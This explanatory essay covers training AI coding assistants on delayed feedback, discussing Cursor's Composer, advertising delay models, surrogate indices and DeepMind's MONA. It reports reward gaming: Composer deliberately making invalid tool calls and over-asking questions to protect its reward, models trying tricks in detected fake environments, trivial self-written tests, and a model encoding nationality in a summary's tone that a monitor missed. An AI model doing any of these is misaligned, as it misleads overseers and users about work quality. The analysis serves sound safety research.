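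Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the version of the model they are about to adjust, or one close to it. Even then the signal is noisy, and they need large batches of data to make progress. Feedback on older versions would make training harder and raise the risk of over-optimising a behaviour, or pushing it past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the method made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long an edit had to last to count, and a fault that surfaced weeks later might not affect either measure.

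Composer also learned two ways to protect its reward without helping anyone. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Discarded examples could not receive a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

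In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and without a change Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor's staff caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

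Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. That is plausible for tricks that annoy people within the hour. But if a fault took 40 days to appear, users would have nothing to object to until about 190 checkpoints later.

### Waiting for a fixed time

Online advertisers have dealt with a similar delay for years. Someone who clicks on an ad may buy the product within minutes or only weeks later, and the advertiser has to keep updating its predictions in the meantime. Their methods can be adapted to an assistant by training a model to predict which replies will fail, instead of which clicks will lead to purchases. Replies with a low predicted chance of failure would earn a high reward.

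The simplest method is to wait for a fixed time and then count every reply without a known failure as sound. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) illustrates the drawback with records from the advertising company Criteo, where 58.7% of purchases came within the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days for the true results would leave the predictions badly out of date, but immediately counting every click without a purchase as a failed ad would bias them.

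Suppose that 10% of an assistant's replies eventually cause a failure, which surfaces after 40 days on average. If a hidden fault is equally likely to surface on any given day, the chance that a reply has visibly failed by day t is

p(1 − e^(−kt)),

where p is 0.1 and k is 1/40. Only 1.6% of replies have shown a failure after a week, compared with 8.9% after 90 days.

Now suppose that the assistant writes 1,000 replies a day and the company has 120 days to collect data. With a longer wait, fewer replies are old enough to use, but the company sees more of their failures:

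| Waiting time | Replies old enough to use | Failures seen | Share of replies wrongly counted as sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 113,000 | about 1,800 | 8.4% |
| 40 days | 80,000 | about 5,100 | 3.7% |
| 90 days | 30,000 | about 2,700 | 1.1% |

Of these three, the 40-day wait gives the company the most failures to learn from. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proves a related result, that when data collection has a fixed deadline, waiting a moderate time before using labels can work better than using them immediately. The theory assumes all the examples come from the same source, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes several times a day.

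Using several waiting times at once reduces the delay. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) divides the time after a click into periods and starts training on each period as soon as it ends, counting a missing response as a negative result only then. For an assistant, this could keep predictions about the first week fairly current, but predictions about the third month would still rely on replies at least 90 days old. At Cursor's pace, those replies would come from more than 400 checkpoints ago.

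### Modelling the delay

A company can also use recent replies if it estimates how many of their failures have not yet shown up. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced this approach for ads, where a purchase can come as much as a month later. A second model predicts the delay, which helps determine whether a missing purchase should count as a negative result or it is too early to tell.

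*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) sets out the mathematics, which can be adapted to an assistant's replies. Let p be the chance that a reply fails and k the rate at which failures surface. A reply whose failure surfaced after d days contributes p·k·e^(−kd) to the calculation, the chance of a failure times the chance of that delay. A reply with no known failure after a days contributes 1 − p + p·e^(−ka), because either it is sound or its failure has not surfaced yet. The estimates of p and k are the values that make the whole record most probable. In the full model, both can vary with the features of each case, such as the type of request.

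Longer silence is then stronger evidence that a reply is sound. In the running example, a reply starts with a 10% chance of being faulty. That chance falls to 8.5% after a week of silence, 5.0% after 30 days and 1.2% after 90.

Safari and colleagues list several assumptions behind the method, including that the underlying probability doesn't change over time and that nearly all the events happen within a known period. Chapelle also assumed that delays follow the exponential curve used here, but the delays before software failures surface often won't. The wholesaler's tax error, for example, was likely to surface at the end of the month, when the owner closed the books, rather than on a random day. The method also counts only failures that someone reports, so p is the chance of a reported failure.

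It is hard to tell from early data whether a few replies are failing quickly or many are failing slowly. If 20% of replies failed after an average of 84 days, 1.6% of all replies would have visibly failed within the first week, the same as in the running example. By day 90 the figure would be 13.1%, compared with 8.9% in the running example, but a company that releases a new version every few hours can't wait that long to find out which explanation is right.

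If a new version's faults take longer to surface than the old one's did, assuming the same delay for both makes the new version look better than it is. Suppose both versions have a 10% failure rate, but the new version's faults are subtler and take 80 days to surface on average, compared with 40 for the old. After 30 days, 3.1% of the new version's replies have visibly failed. An analyst who assumes the 40-day average expects about 53% of failures to have surfaced by then, and so estimates a failure rate of 5.9%.

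### Predicting the outcome from early signals

Medical researchers often use a surrogate, such as the size of a tumour, when the outcome they care about takes years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. A company that wanted to compare two versions of an assistant could use their method as follows:

1. Take old records that contain both early signals, such as complaints and retention, and the later outcome.
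2. Use them to learn how the early signals predict the outcome. The prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Assign users at random to the old or new version and record their early signals.
4. Calculate the index for each user and compare the averages of the two groups.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose participants had been followed for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. Six quarters of data were enough to produce an estimate close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

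The method needs three conditions. The two groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early signals must capture every way the version affects the later outcome, a condition called surrogacy. A given set of early signals must also predict the same outcome in the new experiment as in the old records. If no single set of records shows both which version each user got and the later outcome, the company can't test surrogacy from its data.

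If surrogacy fails, the index can improve while the outcome gets worse. Suppose the only early signal is whether the user complains within a day, and the new version draws fewer complaints because its code hides error messages:

| | Old version | New version, predicted | New version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that draw a complaint | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Later failures after a complaint | 20% | 20% | 20% |
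| Later failures without a complaint | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| Later failures overall | 10.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% |

The index predicts fewer failures, but failures become more common. The new version affects failures in a way that doesn't show up in complaints, so a lack of complaints no longer predicts fewer failures as it did in the old records. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another cause, a hidden factor that affects both the early signal and the outcome. For example, enthusiastic programmers may accept more suggestions and stay with a product longer. An index learned from their records would exaggerate how much accepting suggestions keeps people using the product, and could hide a real loss.

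*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that a short-run effect seldom has the opposite sign to the long-run one. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that in 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months. It concluded that faster testing was probably worth the lost reliability.

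The exceptions often involve content quality, which makes them relevant to assistants. Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant for some users, who put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time within three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group.

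However, the platforms were mostly predicting their own long-term results, such as how many people would still use the product. A surrogate that predicts this perfectly may still poorly measure users' informed interest, since people can keep returning to an assistant that harms them.

A good index can still do better than the short-term measures it combines. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes an effort to raise revenue over 18 months. The index's estimates after the first month of data matched the actual 18-month effect. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the status quo.

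A surrogate is more likely to fail when it is used to train a model than when it is used to choose between two finished versions. One of the experts described a team that finds a link between people's activity after 7 days and after 60, then sends notifications every seven days. Activity at 7 days rises but no longer predicts activity at 60. Reinforcement learning searches for changes like this automatically, so a surrogate that worked well for past versions may fail once it supplies the reward. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company can run only a few to check its surrogates.

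### Correcting an update after the fact

A developer can train on the early signal immediately and correct the model when the late result arrives. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes a simple form of this from advertising. The system first trains on each click as if it had led to no purchase. If a purchase follows, the system adds a second copy of the click with the right label. Without further adjustment, 100 clicks with 10 purchases become 110 examples, of which 9.1% are purchases instead of 10%. That error is easy to undo, but until the purchases arrive, the model still trains on wrong labels for the clicks that lead to them.

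Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, proposes a version for language models. In reinforcement learning, a reply's advantage is roughly how much better it scored than expected, and a higher advantage makes similar replies more likely. The method keeps a queue of replies whose late rewards are still missing. When one arrives, the method adds this correction to the advantage in the next update:

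correction = w × α × ρ × (late reward − early reward).

The factor w shrinks slightly as the delay grows, and α, normally 1, sets the overall strength. ρ is the current model's probability of writing the old reply divided by the original model's, with the ratio capped at 1.

Suppose a piece of code scored 0.9 when the user accepted it, but 0.2 on a slow test that finished 25 updates later. With Raj's settings, w is about 0.975. If the model is now half as likely to write that code, ρ is 0.5 and the correction is 0.975 × 0.5 × (−0.7), or about −0.34. If the model has not changed, the correction is twice as large.

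Raj proves that the corrections add up, on average, to the whole difference between the late and early rewards. The proof requires that every late reward arrives within a known maximum delay, that the weights add up to one and that the model changes little in the meantime. If 15% of the late rewards never arrive, the total correction falls 15% short. Raj also assumes that whether a reward arrives is unrelated to its size, but the late rewards that would reveal hidden failures are the least likely to arrive.

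In a small artificial problem with three states and two actions, the method reduced the error in the resulting policy by a factor of 47.9, compared with ignoring the late rewards (95% confidence interval 20.9 to 151.3). Waiting for each late reward reduced the error by a factor of 27.1 and took 26 times as long. The advantage shrank in larger problems, to an average factor of 4.65 with 20 states and eight actions.

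A test on 500 real replies was less encouraging. The early scores came from an untrained scorer and the late ones from a trained preference model. With a constant delay of five steps, the method reduced the error in the advantages by a factor of 1.38. With variable delays it made almost no difference to the error (factors of 0.96 and 1.02), although cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the scores, rose from −0.22 to about 0.6.

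A likely reason is that the test added each correction to whichever reply the system was processing when the late reward arrived. The total can then be right even though the wrong replies get the credit or blame. Raj has not yet used the method to train a language model from start to finish, and the delays in the experiments were at most a few hundred updates. Across 190 checkpoints, the assumption that the model has barely changed would be much harder to defend.

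Any late correction also depends on knowing which reply to correct. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that the most common method in reinforcement learning gives more credit to actions closer in time to the outcome. That would be a mistake in the wholesaler's case, because the last request before discovering the tax error may have been for a polite letter to a customer.

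### Bringing the outcome forward

Some failures take weeks to surface only because nobody has looked for them. Testing the invoice function on 5,000 items at €1.16 takes seconds and shows that it returns €600 in tax instead of €580. A developer can run such a test before the reward is due, and then doesn't need to wait, estimate a delay or work out later which reply was at fault.

Cursor does most of its training for Composer this way, using simulated projects where it can run the model's code immediately. Cursor also credits more complex training environments for part of the improvement in a later version, Composer 2.5.

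But a test can reveal only the faults someone thought to check for. The €600 is wrong only if tax is due on the total, and a tester who didn't know the rule would have accepted it. Simulated projects can also differ from real ones in ways a model detects. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and will try tricks there to get a better reward.

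Advice is harder to test in advance than code. The closest equivalent to a code test is Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight, which depends on how well the simulator predicts what happens in people's lives.

### Rewarding a lack of complaints

All of these methods need some record of failure. If a developer rewards replies with no recorded failure, training will favour both sound replies and replies whose failures go unrecorded.

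Suppose an assistant can write a function in two ways. The first is faulty 10% of the time, and users report 60% of the faults because the program stops with a clear error message. The second is faulty 15% of the time but hides its errors, so users report only 20% of the faults. Users therefore report faults in 6% of replies written the first way and 3% of those written the second way. Penalizing the assistant for each report would train it to write the second way, which produces faulty code more often.

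Faults that nobody can trace have the same advantage. They include the missing checks that SZZ overlooks, and faults in code that the user pastes in by hand, because Git records the user as the author.

Training can also reward a model for faults that surface late. With a 30-day waiting period, a fault that surfaces on day 31 carries no penalty. A delay model based on old versions will underestimate faults that take longer to surface, as in the example of the subtler version.

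The assistant doesn't have to intend any of this. Composer's broken tool calls were a small case of the same problem, since the model gained from them by keeping its failures out of the data. Cursor could fix that by counting the discarded examples as negative. Counting every reply that draws no complaint as negative wouldn't work, because most of those replies are sound.

### Approval without waiting for results

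Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") for keeping distant results out of the reward altogether. They are mainly concerned about plans in which an early step earns little by itself but sets up a high reward later, in a way that people would reject if they understood it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise the current reward plus all later ones:

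r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ gives later rewards less weight. If an early step leads to a high reward later, training reinforces that step whether or not anyone knows why it worked. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

r₀ + A.

A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future, made without seeing the results. The assistant can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

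In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, and the program earned one for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Another training method, MONA, used the same rewards and differed only in not counting the program's reward towards the test-writing step. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs were better.

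In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model could without using nationality.

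Farquhar and colleagues then reintroduced some outcomes by basing the approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The hidden signals returned, because a summary could gain approval by influencing that decision. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a risk of hindsight feedback, including the kind Liang and colleagues use. But the outcome in this task rewarded discrimination by design. The result shows that outcome-based approval can bring back a flaw in the measured outcome, but it is weaker evidence against using an outcome that tracks the user's interest.

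MONA also doesn't prevent the simplest failures. A single flattering reply that persuades the overseer earns approval immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't solve this. Training on thumbs-up ratings is already short-sighted in MONA's sense, but it lacks an overseer who considers the consequences and has the knowledge to judge them.

The method also gives up good strategies that nobody would have approved beforehand. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled top players during a 2016 match and later proved brilliant. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

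For ordinary advice and code, the loss would be less dramatic but more frequent. An overseer who believes tax should be rounded on each line will approve the wholesaler's function every time, and the wrong month-end total can't change the reward. Reviewers could study such failures and apply what they learn to new replies. But the more closely their approval follows the assistant's own results, the more it restores the incentives MONA is meant to remove.
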